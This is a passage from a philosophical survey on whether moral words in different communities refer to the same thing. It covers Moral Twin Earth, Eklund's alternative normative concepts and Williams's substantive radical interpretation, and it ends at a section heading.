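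The villagers' statements are also imperfect evidence of what their word applies to. Väyrynen, in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, observes that people sometimes withhold a word because it would be misleading or inappropriate, even though they think it applies. The villagers might privately think that the nurse's work is unchaste, but not say so because they are grateful to her. Väyrynen also mentions Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic*, who despises justice but seems to be talking about the same thing as the people who praise it. So someone can apparently use "just" competently without thinking that justice is good, although Thrasymachus surely has some idea why other people admire it.

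### Does an observer need the same emotions?

Koons takes McDowell to mean that only a creature with our emotions could follow our moral concepts, and he has two objections. First, very different physical systems could have beliefs, and their belief states may have nothing in common except that they are beliefs. The concept of belief would then be shapeless, yet we do not need any particular emotion to apply it. So even if cruelty is shapeless too, it follows only that we need the concept of cruelty to recognise cruel acts. Second, Koons points to Robert Harris, who killed for thrills and knew that it was wrong but did not care, and to psychologists' reports of cold or manipulative people who read other people's feelings well.

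The point about belief is strong, but Harris is not a counterexample to McDowell's claim. In the passage Koons quotes, McDowell sees "no difficulty" in following a community's use of a word without sharing its admiration. He denies only that someone could do so without trying to make sense of that admiration. Harris had lived among people with ordinary moral feelings and could have made sense of those feelings.

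Kirchin finds a similar ambiguity in a remark by Bernard Williams. Williams recalled hearing from Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch that people might be unable to pick up an evaluative concept without sharing its "evaluative interest". If sharing the interest means holding the values, nobody could understand a foreign morality, or even a neighbour who valued different things. Kirchin does not accept that we have to hold the values. He describes one group who have our concept of taboo but apply it to acts and people that we would not expect. A second group have "schmaboo", which is like taboo except that it does not apply after dark, covers only what physically disabled people do, and carries the death penalty. He thinks there is a vague area between such cases, and that an anthropologist needs skill and judgement to tell them apart.

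A visitor could memorise the rules for schmaboo in a minute, but she would not know whether the word applied at dusk, or to a man with a broken leg, until she could imagine why anyone cared about the rules.

Koons uses a more extreme test case. Every so often, a human does something that makes all the Martians nearby run away screaming and kill themselves. The Martians have a moral concept for such acts, but their emotions differ from ours and we can find no pattern in what triggers them. Koons thinks we would still be obliged to listen if a Martian warned us that we were about to do it again. That seems right, but we can explain the obligation with concepts we already have, since we know the Martians will die.

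Koons then supposes that the Martians tell a man to kill his mother because doing so would have a quality he cannot detect. He refuses because it would be cruel, and they cannot detect cruelty. Neither side can check the other's claim, but they can still argue about what he ought to do. He can point out, for example, that his mother does not want to die, and they can try to explain why their reason is more important. Koons denies that if nobody gives way, each side must be right by its own standards. We might never persuade a blind species that navigates by echoes that a woman was blushing, but her face would still be red. The comparison helps only if there is a moral fact for the Martians to miss, and Koons accepts that failure to agree doesn't show whether there is one.

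### Different kinds of action

Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, thinks that some communities cannot disagree about what people may do, even if they understand each other's concepts. People mostly choose from a stock of types of action that their community has taught them, which he calls "doables". Unlike an apple, which is on the tree before anyone picks it, an action of a given type exists, on his view, only because someone has acted with that type in mind. He argues that two communities with different stocks of actions face different choices, so they have no common question about which choices are permissible.

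His examples come largely from anthropologists and linguists. A Javanese man told Clifford Geertz that if someone saw him go off to the south and his son later asked where he had gone, that person would claim not to know. This is *étok-étok*, a kind of proper lying that needs no reason, although in small matters people do need a reason to tell the truth. Russians distinguish an outright lie from *vranyo*, a tall story that the teller does not quite expect anyone to believe and a polite listener hears with a straight face. The Ilongot of the Philippines do not exactly make promises, but swear oaths that name a disaster to befall the speaker if he fails. When Ilongot friends missed appointments with the anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo, they talked of gifts that might calm her anger, but did not apologise.

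According to Velleman, an American who says that the Javanese ought to tell the truth is comparing étok-étok with an act that may not be among their options. Telling the truth where the normal alternative is étok-étok may be a different choice from telling the truth where the alternative is a lie. Velleman says that if the American learns what the options are and still objects, she is disagreeing "as one Javanese with another".

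That seems to allow as much disagreement as a critic could want. Suppose the son is looking for his father because his mother is dying, and a neighbour who saw the father leave says he does not know where the father went. The American fully understands étok-étok, but she thinks the neighbour should have told the son. She need not become Javanese to think this, because her reason is that the mother is dying, and the Javanese understand that as well as she does. Velleman is right that she would misdescribe the neighbour if she simply called him a liar. But people who would describe the neighbour's answer in different words can still argue about whether he should have told the son where his father went.

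## Does another community mean "right" if its word guides conduct but applies to different acts?

The American and the Javanese neighbour can argue about what he should have told the son because each has a word for "should". An interpreter who meets a new people cannot assume they have one. Suppose she finds a word they use to end deliberation, to praise and to blame, much as we use "right", but they apply it to acts we think wrong. If she translates it as "right", she has to report that they disagree with us about what is right. If she decides it means something else, then what they say may be true, and they are talking about a different subject from us.

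### A missionary, a twin planet and two cities

R. M. Hare described such a case in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that translates one of their words as "good". He applies the word to people who are meek and gentle, while the cannibals apply it to bold men who collect a great many scalps. Hare thought that the two sides obviously contradict each other, because both use the word to commend people but disagree about whom to commend. An interpreter who looked only at what prompts the cannibals' word might decide that it means "bold and rich in scalps". If that were its meaning, the missionary would not contradict them by saying that such men are not good, since he knows that they are bold and own scalps. Hare concluded that commending is the core of what "good" means, and that the descriptions people associate with the word can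 vary.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published a more elaborate case, Moral Twin Earth, in the early 1990s. They adapted Hilary Putnam's story of a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Most philosophers agree that "water" refers to XYZ there. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local denies it, both can be right, and the visitor should stop translating the local word as "water".

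*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* sets out Horgan and Timmons's argument against Richard Boyd's causal theory of moral words, which says that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. In the thought experiment, a consequentialist property, such as maximising net happiness, regulates the use of "good" on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, a deontological property regulates it, such as passing Kant's categorical imperative test. Twin Earthlings call an option good if they can will it as a universal law, and resent people who take options that fail this test. The word guides deliberation and feelings in the same way on both planets, but the causal theory implies that it refers to different things. A dispute between the planets about killing an innocent person would then be no more genuine than the one about water. Horgan and Timmons think it clear that "good" has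 the same reference on both planets, so they reject the causal theory for moral words.

Williams describes the shared role more exactly in his story of two communities, Utilitas and Kantopia. In both, judging an act wrong makes people blame the agent unless she has an excuse, and judging that it is not wrong stops them from blaming her. Citizens of Utilitas blame people for producing less happiness than they could have, while Kantopians blame people for acts they could not will as a general law. A Kantopian says it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save many lives, and a citizen of Utilitas denies it. Williams invites us to agree that they hold conflicting views on a common topic. If so, their concepts must pick out the same property, and one community must be largely mistaken about it. Williams assumes for illustration that wrongness is violating the categorical imperative, which puts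 Utilitas in error, but his argument doesn't depend on that choice.

This verdict fits badly with the correspondence half of charity. As with the slave market, an interpreter could make nearly all of each community's moral beliefs true by taking its word to mean whatever the citizens apply it to. If she instead translates both words as "wrong", she has to attribute a great deal of moral error to at least one community. Anyone who still prefers that translation must think that what people do with a moral word can matter more than how many truths they state with it.

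### Do the communities really disagree?

The comparison with water helps explain why so many philosophers see a disagreement. If the visitor and the local learned all the chemistry, and exactly how each uses "water", they would have nothing left to argue about. But a Kantopian and a citizen of Utilitas who knew just as much about each other's words would still be at odds over whether to kill the innocent person, and each would blame the other for choosing differently.

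But people can be at odds without contradicting each other. David Copp and David Merli suggest that communities like these disagree about what to do, but not about morality. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell think the dispute is metalinguistic, meaning that it is about how to use a word. Two people who know a man's exact height may argue in the same way about whether to call him tall. Janice Dowell doubts that our judgements about these stories are evidence at all. She thinks competence in English does not equip speakers to tell whether a word in an invented rival language means the same as one of theirs.

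We also know little about how widely people share the judgement. Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, remarked that nobody had tried to test the argument's core assumption in nearly thirty years of replies. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the judgement against Jorn Sonderholm's 2013 attempt to debunk it.

Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids most of these doubts by leaving out the second speaker. In his story Alien Nurse, an astronaut wakes up in a strange hospital after a crash. A nurse explains that the astronaut comes from one of two nearly identical planets. On C-Earth, aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, and after millennia of debate people have organised their society around consequentialism. On D-Earth, treating others as ends in themselves regulates moral concepts, and people have settled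 on deontology. The nurse asks about pushing a fat man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. The astronaut is sure it would be wrong. Then investigators find that the spaceship came from C-Earth, so the crash has apparently scrambled the astronaut's moral judgement.

If the causal theory were true, this news should settle that pushing the man is right, but Sinhababu thinks it plainly does not. He contrasts this with someone who learns, after a similar injury, that XYZ regulates her community's use of "water". She would accept that water is XYZ, whatever she had thought before. For readers who already find consequentialism attractive, he replaces C-Earth with K-Earth, where "right" applies to killing strangers.

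His other story, Grim Arc, is about a woman who had expected her society's old racist and sexist norms to fade away. Politicians then begin to win high office by proudly defending them. She wonders whether race, class and gender might be the strongest influences on moral concepts over the whole of history. If so, the causal theory implies that racism and sexism are right. Sinhababu says that he would give up his belief that water is H2O if he were wrong about what regulates "water", but would not give up his belief that racism is wrong on such grounds.

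Nobody in these stories has to compare two languages, so Dowell's objection does not apply to them. Copp and Merli's suggestion doesn't help either, because the astronaut still thinks that pushing the man is morally wrong, not merely that she wouldn't do it. The stories therefore count against theories on which a community's surroundings and history fix what its moral words refer to. They are weaker evidence that Utilitas and Kantopia share a subject, because the two communities' words might differ in reference for some other reason. *'Good' On Twin Earth* (Sayre-McCord 1997), for instance, makes sameness of meaning depend on whether the same moral kind regulates both uses, and leaves the moral kinds to be determined by moral theory.

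### Eklund's Tragic

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks what would follow if two communities' words had the same role but referred to different things. In his scenario Alternative, which Lau quotes in full in *How to choose normative concepts* (2022), a community speaks a language much like English. Its words "good", "right" and "ought" have the same normative roles as ours but are not true of the same things. Its speakers may therefore be entirely correct about what is "right" in their sense, and always do it, without ever aiming at what is right in ours.

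Eklund's *Normative thought and the boundaries of language* calls such a community the Tragic. They care deeply about doing what they call "right", even when it is against their own interests, and they are very good at finding out what it is. But their word is true of some acts we would find odious, such as brutally sacrificing a small child for a supposed greater goal. We may pity the Tragic for using the wrong concepts, and they may pity us for the same reason.

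Eklund writes "right*" and "ought*" for alternative concepts of this kind. An interpreter could borrow the Tragic's word and explain both what it is true of and what they do with it, as the outsider did with "plonk". The interpreter would then have no further problem understanding them.

The remaining problem is how to criticise such a community. In his review of the book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson illustrates this with Bad Guy, who does terrible things that fit his own community's concepts perfectly. You tell him that he ought not to have done something. He replies, truly, that he ought* to have done it, using his community's concept. You say he had no good reason to do it, and he says he had an excellent reason*. If you can criticise him only with your normative concepts, he can make a matching criticism of you with his, and neither of you need be mistaken, a symmetry McPherson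 calls alarming.

Many moral realists could accept the symmetry. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, defines mere realism as the view that some normative claims are objectively true. This is compatible with there also being objective truths about what we ought* to do. An ardent realist wants more, since she believes that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. The fact that sparing the child is objectively right isn't enough for her, because sacrificing the child is objectively right*, and the property of being right* is just as real as the property of being right. She needs some further sense in which reality favours doing what is right over doing what is right*.

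McPherson objects that "reality favours" is only a metaphor, and that Eklund doesn't identify any actual philosophers as ardent realists. He also thinks the symmetry will worry many people who are not ardent realists. He seems right, because a person can be disturbed by the thought that her deepest moral concepts might be one set among many, and no better than the others, without having a theory of what reality favours.

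### Which concepts ought we to use?

When we ask which concepts we ought to use, we are already using "ought". It may be true that we ought to use "ought", and equally true that we ought* to use "ought*". In his piece for Oxford University Press, Eklund says that using our own concepts to justify those same concepts may be like a corrupt administration asserting its own legitimacy.

We could try to ask the question without normative words. Some philosophers think that certain properties are more fundamental or natural than others, so we might ask whether "right" or "right*" picks out the more natural one. Clarke-Doane quotes an example from Eklund's book in which two communities apply "tasty" to different foods. One community happens to like foods that contain a particular chemical element, so its word picks out the more fundamental property. Nobody would conclude that its members have better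 taste. Likewise, learning that rightness* was more natural than rightness would be no reason to sacrifice a child. So we either use a concept whose standing is in doubt or ask about something that does not seem to matter.

Perhaps, then, there is no further question. We care about what we ought to do, and it is unclear why the existence of some other property should disturb us. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, presents a version of this reply using a property he calls ought+, which is just like ought except that nobody ever ought+ to help someone cross the street on a Thursday. If ought exists, so does ought+, but this gives nobody any reason to doubt that she should help people cross on Thursdays.

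Eklund looks for a feature that serious alternatives share with ought and that ought+ lacks. Normative role is an obvious candidate, since no one uses ought+ to deliberate or to blame people. But we can imagine people who do, and who would feel guilty after helping an old man across the road on a Thursday and think us depraved for doing the same. They would challenge the ardent realist as much as the Tragic do, although their concept is much sillier and their conduct much less horrible. So the example of ought+ gives us good reason not to find mere alternatives alarming, but it does not supply the objective favouring that the ardent realist wants.

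She could instead deny that the Tragic are possible, by holding that any concept with the normative role of "right" must refer to rightness. The Tragic would then have false beliefs about what is right. Eklund thinks this is her only potentially defensible option, but he finds it mysterious how a concept's role in guiding action could fix what it refers to. Leading theories of reference appeal to other factors as well, such as causes. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, argue that we should reject the idea that normative role fixes reference.

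Even if it is true, the problem may come back in another form. Lau imagines people who have a concept blame*, which involves slightly different behaviour and feelings from blame. Their moral concepts would not have quite the same role as ours, and so might refer to different things. Lau adds that having no rivals would not make our concepts special. If a capricious god had made it impossible for us to use any others, we would hardly conclude that reality favoured ours in the sense the ardent realist cares about. Eklund compares this to someone writing a song and being the only person ever to sing it, which does not make the performance good.

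According to Lau, her best hope is to define what it is for a concept to be privileged, as chemists discovered that to be water is to be H2O. The chemists' definition doesn't repeat the word "water", and it doesn't change the subject. A similar definition of privilege would avoid both difficulties with stating the question. But chemists could establish their definition by showing that water and H2O have the same physical properties, and it is hard to think of a similar test for privilege that the Tragic would have to accept. The remaining possibility, which Eklund calls "rather desperate", is that there is a fact about which concepts are privileged but nobody can express it.

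### Can expressivists escape the problem?

Expressivists hold that moral sentences get their meaning from the attitudes they express, and that moral thoughts do not fundamentally represent facts. They can easily explain the missionary's quarrel with the cannibals, since the two sides express opposed attitudes. One might hope that they could deal with the Tragic as easily.

Eklund's 2026 paper considers how expressivists might argue that our "ought" and the Tragic's "ought*" apply to the same acts. Many expressivists think that calling a claim true is just making it again. Suppose that both "one ought to do this" and "one ought* to do this" express approval. Then a speaker will call either sentence true exactly when she approves of the act, and will conclude that we ought* to do whatever we ought to do. But a speaker from the Tragic could reason the same way and conclude that we ought to sacrifice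 the child. As Eklund says, the argument reflects only the fact that a speaker expresses approval in the same way with both words, which has nothing to do with what reality favours.

Other expressivists rely on how much we need a concept like "ought". Allan Gibbard writes of the "last ought before action", the concept we use when all the facts are in and we are asking what to do. Perhaps nobody could think normatively without a concept that plays this part. But even if everyone has such a concept, it doesn't follow that all these concepts refer to the same thing. Hare went further and tried to derive a version of consequentialism from the claim that moral judgements are prescriptive, universal and overriding. If he succeeded, he would have given the ardent realist much of what she wants without appealing to moral facts. But a realist could use the same derivation. And the more specifically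 we define the role of moral judgements, the easier it is to imagine people whose judgements play a slightly different role.

Camil Golub, in *Quasi-Naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts*, argues that expressivists can do better. If the concepts of the Tragic are too different from ours to compete with ours, we can ignore them. If they do compete, who is right is an ordinary moral question, and we can argue that sacrificing children is wrong and that the claims of the Tragic are false.

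Eklund asks why the Tragic's claims would be false and ours true. If it is because of how the world is, or because the shared role fixes what both words refer to, realists can say the same. Golub might mean instead that moral inquiry itself determines what is true. But then the Tragic may reach different truths through their own inquiries, unless something explains why all properly conducted inquiry would reach the same conclusions. A Golub-style expressivist could reply that we shouldn't demand an explanation from outside moral argument. That position is respectable and may be the best way of living with the Tragic, but the Tragic could adopt it too.

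### The difficulty is about action

Justin Clarke-Doane thinks that the focus on what words refer to misses the main difficulty. His *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) discusses Timothy Williamson's 2025 book, which holds that there are mind-independent truths about value and that we know many of them. Sharon Street had objected to realists like Boyd that other communities' evaluative words might refer to other properties, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would show whose sense of "good" was better. Williamson replies that both communities could still be stating mind-independent truths.

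Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson but finds the reply insufficient for practical purposes. Suppose our "ought" refers to a property that killing one person to save five has, and a twin community's "ought" refers to a property that letting the five die has. Both communities may know every fact about both properties and not contradict each other. But they cannot both get their way, and someone who knows all these facts still has to decide which property to follow. If an expert on language told her that everyone's "ought" referred to the same property, she would still have to decide whether to kill the one. Clarke-Doane concludes that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

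Clarke-Doane argues against the reply that knowing what one ought to do just is having settled what to do. If "settling" is a factual relation between knowledge and action, there will also be a relation, settling*, between knowledge of what we ought* to do and action. If settling is instead forming a commitment, then the commitment ends deliberation, rather than a piece of knowledge. He also doubts that we need normative knowledge to decide what to do. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that he is drowning and that we can reach him, but perhaps not that helping would be good.

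In his earlier paper, Eklund objected to how Clarke-Doane had stated this kind of argument. He argued that the existence of ought* does not make the view that we ought to save the child and the view that we ought not to equally true. At most one of them is true, and Clarke-Doane had not ruled out that knowing which one is enough to resolve our deliberation.

Whether the question of what to do stays open seems to depend on the person. Someone who knows about ought+ but isn't inclined to follow it will not hesitate at the kerb on a Thursday. A traveller who grew up partly among the Tragic, and is inclined to follow both "ought" and "ought*", still has to decide what to do. Clarke-Doane could take this as support, since the two people differ in motivation, not knowledge. But it also means learning about the Tragic need not unsettle anyone who has no wish to live as they do.

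### Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on ethics and artificial intelligence, holds that aliens could have different desires from ours, but that this would not give them an "ought" of their own. His 2008 essay "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" describes creatures who care above all about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They argue and fight wars over which sizes are correct. The correct sizes are prime numbers, although the creatures have never put it that way. Hare might well translate their word "correct" with one of our own words of commendation, because of how they use it. Yudkowsky would not translate it as "right", because on his view "right" names our standard and the creatures choose by a different one. They are not talking about morality, so they are not wrong about it.

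If "right" meant "whatever a creature most wants", a drug that made us want to murder people would make murder right. Yudkowsky avoids this result by tying the word to a particular standard rather than to whatever standard someone happens to follow. He can say it is simply true that saving a child is better than building a heap of thirteen pebbles. This is close to what Eklund calls mere realism. The pebble-sorters could say with equal truth that saving the child is not "correct", and Yudkowsky need not find that alarming.

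If an interpreter follows his choice of words and reports only that the pebble-sorters have beliefs about prime numbers, her readers will not learn that a sorter who builds a heap of 91, which is 7 times 13, may feel ashamed of it. She would have to add that the sorter's belief about the number guides his conduct as our moral beliefs guide ours. "Ought" might have a common meaning but a different standard for each community, just as "this planet" has the same meaning on Mars and Earth but refers to a different planet on each.

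Yudkowsky's view also has trouble with disagreements among humans. It works best if people share one underlying standard and disagree mainly because they have not thought it through. The northern and southern villagers may not share one, since they could know all the facts about the old thief and still differ over whether he deserves to suffer. If their standards differ, then on Yudkowsky's view the two villages are not disagreeing about what is right, and one of them may be in the same position as the pebble-sorters, which most people would find harder to believe of their neighbours.

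## Do the real reasons for action, and not the interpreter's opinions, settle what a moral word refers to?

Eklund thought the ardent realist's best hope was to hold that any concept with the normative role of "right" must refer to rightness, but found it mysterious how a concept's role could determine what it refers to. Williams's explanation is that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which she responds best to the reasons there really are. If it is reasonable to blame people only for acting wrongly, then a concept that regularly leads its users to blame people should refer to wrongness, because otherwise their blame would make no sense. This holds even if they are badly mistaken about which acts are wrong.

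### Mud and emeralds

Williams calls his theory substantive radical interpretation. He takes for granted what an agent experiences and what she does, and leaves another theory to explain how experiences and actions come to be about anything. Her beliefs and desires have to make sense of her actions in light of her experiences. They must also, as far as possible, be ones she has good reason to have, because consistency alone doesn't rule out the bubble interpretation. This favours the sensible interpretation of the woman at the postbox, since a sister's need is a good reason to send money, and nobody has a good reason to post envelopes for its own sake.

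Suppose a woman walks into a wet field and comes back with a saucer of mud. She might want the mud for its own sake, or she might want to pot a seedling and think the mud will do. Both interpretations make her consistent, but Williams thinks there is something crazy about a basic desire for a saucer of mud, in a way that goes deeper than an ordinary false belief or an unpleasant wish. So, other things being equal, she wants to pot a seedling. But if she owns no plants and has forty more saucers of mud on a shelf, she may really want mud. On this theory, the correct interpretation is the most reasonable one available, even if it isn't very reasonable. The rain-lover can therefore have her odd desire too, if that is the most reasonable interpretation of her.

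The theory treats beliefs in the same way, as Williams shows with an example from Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain time T, or blue and not observed until after T. Before T, a jeweller examines 500 emeralds and finds that all of them are green, and therefore also grue. She concludes that all emeralds are G, and her interpreter has to decide whether G means green or grue. If it means grue, she expects emeralds first seen after T to be blue. Either belief is consistent with her evidence, given suitable background beliefs. But most of us think that 500 green emeralds are a reason to expect more green ones and no reason to expect blue ones. If we are right, she responds better to her evidence if G means green, so other things being equal, G means green.

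Subjective Bayesians disagree. They think that any consistent set of starting beliefs is as good as any other, so they would not consider the jeweller less reasonable for expecting blue emeralds. Williams does not try to prove them wrong. His theory takes its account of reasons from epistemology and ethics, so anyone who disputes the account may also dispute what the jeweller believes.

### Why Sally's concept refers to wrongness

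Williams applies the theory to what he calls the stability thesis:

Whenever a concept W plays a certain role R in someone's thinking, it must denote a certain property P.

He takes R to be the link with blame that the concept of wrongness has in Utilitas and Kantopia. He takes P to be wrongness, and again assumes for illustration that wrongness is the property of violating Kant's categorical imperative. Readers can substitute another moral theory or role. Ralph Wedgwood, for example, connects the concept of wrongness with preferences about what to do rather than with blame.

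Sally has found out that Harry cheated in his exams and voted tactically in an election. She judges that the cheating was W and blames him for it, but she judges that the tactical voting was not W and doesn't blame him for that. Her concept W therefore plays role R, and the question is what W refers to.

According to substantive radical interpretation, the correct interpretation of Sally is the one that makes her as reasonable as possible overall. Williams also assumes that this interpretation makes the link between her W-judgements and her blame as reasonable as possible. He calls this assumption conceptual-role determinism. Without it, an interpretation might make sense of her blame but make the rest of her thinking so unreasonable that another interpretation would be better.

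He then needs four normative premises about an agent who responds perfectly to reasons:

1. If she judges that Harry's cheating was wrong and that he had no excuse, this makes her blame him.
2. If a feature does not entail wrongness, judging that the cheating had it would not make her blame him.
3. If she judges that Harry's tactical voting was not wrong, this makes her refrain from blaming him.
4. If wrongness does not entail a feature, judging that the tactical voting lacked it would not make her refrain from blaming him.

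All four concern what a judgement does directly, without the help of further beliefs, and in a way that no further belief could cancel.

By premise 1, Sally's blame is reasonable if W refers to wrongness. Premise 2 rules out interpreting W as "produced less happiness than he could have", since, on the Kantian assumption, an act can have that feature without being wrong. Premise 4 rules out properties narrower than wrongness, such as being deceptive in pursuit of self-interest. If Sally had judged only that Harry's vote was not deceptive in that way, letting him off would be unreasonable, because the vote might have been wrong for some other reason. So W must refer to a property that entails wrongness and is entailed by it, and Williams concludes that this property is wrongness.

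This argument does not depend on Sally's own moral theory. Suppose she is a utilitarian who thinks Harry's cheating was W because it failed to maximise happiness. She still infers that the cheating was W, and then blames Harry because it was W, rather than blaming him directly for the lost happiness. If we took W to mean "failed to maximise happiness", her moral beliefs would all come out true, but the basic link between her W-judgements and her blame would be unreasonable. On Williams's theory, it is better to interpret her as blaming people for what she takes to be wrong, and as having a false theory of wrongness.

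### What the interpreter has to know

Sally and her interpreter could disagree about nearly every moral question and the argument would still work. The argument requires that it be reasonable for Sally to blame people for acting wrongly and for nothing else, whether or not she or her interpreter believes this. Lewis thought that we should judge what Karl ought to believe and desire by our own opinions, since we have no better ones. Williams can accept this as advice, but if our opinions about reasons are mistaken, we may misinterpret Karl, just as a doctor with mistaken opinions about symptoms may misdiagnose a patient.

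An interpreter does not need the correct moral theory to translate a moral word. A utilitarian could translate Sally's W as "wrong" because she notices that judging an act to be W leads Sally to blame people, and knows that people deserve blame for acting wrongly. If wrongness is violating the categorical imperative, her translation is still correct, although she doesn't know which property either word refers to. In the same way, people could translate a foreign word as "water" before anyone knew any chemistry. But the interpreter does need some normative beliefs. Someone who had never thought of blame as reasonable or unreasonable could not use this method, although Sally's concept would still refer to wrongness.

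The theory can also explain how the slave-owning cities might be wrong about the market. Suppose calling a sale "fine" makes the citizens admire the seller and want to imitate him. If it is reasonable to respond this way only to what is good, then "fine" should refer to goodness, and the citizens' praise would be false even if they all agreed with it.

These results depend on there being real reasons. Williams assumes that some property of wrongness exists, whether natural or non-natural. He thinks even an expressivist can accept the argument if she does not offer expressivism as a rival theory of content. But if Mackie was right that nothing is really wrong, there is no such property for W to refer to. And if nobody had any reason to believe one thing rather than another, expecting green emeralds would be no more reasonable than expecting blue ones, and the theory could not even explain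 why G means green.

The Tragic raise a subtler problem, because there may also be reasons*, which favour doing what is right* over doing what is right. A theory of content that required people to respond to reasons* would imply that the Tragic's word refers to rightness*, so that they speak truly when they call sacrificing a child "right". The ardent realist therefore has to explain why reasons, rather than reasons*, settle what people think. Williams could say that a theory based on reasons* describes other states, belief* and meaning*, rather than belief and meaning, but the Tragic could say the same about his theory. Williams can still explain why people with very different moral opinions share a subject, as long as we may take our own notion of a reason for granted. The ardent realist, however, wanted a justification for taking it for granted.

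### If moral reasons depend on what people want

The four premises apply to every agent, whatever she wants. Peter Railton and Richard Boyd, however, think that a person has moral reasons only because she has certain aims, though they take these aims to be deeply rooted in human nature. Williams says that his argument, as he states it, requires Railton and Boyd to be wrong.

If they are right, he would fall back on a restricted thesis. Let T be whatever aim moral reasons depend on. The premises and the conclusion would then cover only agents with aim T, so the conclusion would be that for any such agent, a concept that plays role R denotes P. Suppose T is the aim of living on good terms with other people. Kantopians and the citizens of Utilitas could all have this aim, and they would then be talking about the same thing even if they disagreed about whether to kill one person to save many.

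The restriction would matter for creatures without the aim. Members of a solitary species, for example, might meet only to mate and not care what terms they are on with each other, yet have a concept that makes them blame others for trespassing. We might want to translate it as "wrong", but under the restricted thesis we could not be sure that it refers to what our word refers to. So the view again requires shared values, though far fewer than Davidson required. Two agents would have to share one aim, but they could differ in most of their other wants and in nearly all their moral opinions. This may weaken Williams's position only a little where human beings are concerned. It weakens his position more for agents whose nature differs from ours, and the stability thesis was most striking when it applied to them as well.

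### A community of egoists

Philosophers often attribute to Lewis another explanation of why "green" does not mean grue. On this account, some properties, which Lewis called natural, mark deeper divisions in the world than others, and the properties of basic physics, such as charge, mark the deepest. A word refers to whichever property best combines being natural with making the speakers' firmest beliefs true. Philosophers call natural properties reference magnets because they attract reference in this way.

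Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson argued in 2016 that reference magnetism explains why moral words are stable in what they refer to. Moral properties seem far from physics, so Dunaway and McPherson suggest that the basic properties of any serious science are perfectly natural, and they count moral theory as such a science. More of what the citizens of Utilitas believe would be true if their word "permissible" meant "maximises happiness". But if the Kantians are right, permissibility is so much more natural than maximising happiness that the word still refers to permissibility.

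Williams answers with a community of egoists who have a concept that plays the role of wrongness and think an act is wrong if it fails to maximise the agent's self-interest. Maximising self-interest may well have a basic place in economics, psychology or the theory of prudence. If so, it is as natural as permissibility by Dunaway and McPherson's standard, and it fits the egoists' beliefs much better. Dunaway and McPherson's theory then implies that the egoists' word is about self-interest and that the egoists are right about nearly everything they call wrong, which contradicts the stability thesis. Williams thinks a better account of naturalness won't help, because there will always be some other highly natural property that a community could mistake for wrongness.

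This objection does not affect someone who thinks the egoists are just talking about self-interest, but Dunaway and McPherson cannot hold that view because they set out to explain stability. On Williams's theory, it is unreasonable to blame people merely for neglecting their interests, so the egoists' concept refers to wrongness and their view of wrongness is false.

He can also explain why reference magnetism looked plausible. Suppose we have more reason to generalise about natural properties than about unnatural ones, which he admits is contentious. A word that people use for generalising, as the jeweller uses G, will then tend to refer to something natural. But this tendency depends on people using the word that way. A philosopher who understands "grue" and refuses to generalise with it does mean grue, because her refusal would be unreasonable if the word referred to greenness.

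### Suzy and the Klingon

Conceptual-role determinism does not hold for everyone, as Williams shows with the example of Suzy. Her concept W makes her blame people just as Sally's does. But whenever Suzy judges that an act fails to maximise happiness, she concludes directly that it is W, and nothing could stop her from doing so. If W refers to wrongness, her blame is reasonable but the way she forms her W-judgements is not. If it refers to failing to maximise happiness, the reverse is true. Williams sees no principled way to choose between the two interpretations, so he accepts that Suzy's concept does not determinately refer to wrongness. He therefore limits the stability thesis to concepts for which conceptual-role determinism holds.

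The utilitarian Sally may blame the same people as Suzy. But Williams supposes that Sally became a utilitarian by thinking about many cases and arguing about them with people she trusts. Her belief is therefore reasonable, though false, and her habit of blaming people for what she believes to be wrong is reasonable too. Reinterpreting W would make her more accurate but less reasonable, and under the theory, the better interpretation is the one that makes her more reasonable.

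Another objection comes from philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy, who think an act's wrongness is not itself a reason to blame anyone. On their view, the reason to blame Harry is, say, that he was deceitful, and adding that he acted wrongly would count the same reason twice. Williams replies that his premises describe what a reasonable person would do, not what her reasons are. Suppose Sally knows only that Harry told tales about someone and that he was being either spiteful or deceitful. She should blame him, although she cannot tell which of the two is the reason. She should also blame him if she knows only that he acted wrongly. Williams also allows that someone may blame Harry as soon as she sees that he was deceitful, without first thinking that deceit is wrong.

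His hardest case is Sarpek, a Klingon whose morality is all about personal honour and purity. Sarpek judges that Theresa's kindness was wrong and blames her for it. It seems odd to suppose that blaming someone for being kind could be a response to reasons. Williams considers three descriptions of Sarpek and does not choose between them:

- Sarpek's upbringing and experience make both his belief and his blame reasonable. The argument then applies to him as it does to Sally.
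- Neither is reasonable, perhaps because nobody could be justified in believing anything so horrible. Another interpretation might then make his beliefs more reasonable and his blame less so, and he would be in Suzy's position.
- His belief is reasonable but his blame is not, because Theresa does not deserve it. This threatens premise 1, which requires a reasonable agent to blame people whenever she judges that they acted wrongly and without excuse.

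Williams would keep premise 1 even if the last description is correct. Sarpek then can't be perfectly reasonable whatever he does, because he must hold an unjustified belief, blame Theresa unfairly, or fail to blame someone he thinks has done wrong. No reinterpretation would remove the fault, so his concept may as well refer to wrongness. This seems a fair reply, since people with bad information often can't get everything right.

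### Does the role settle too little?

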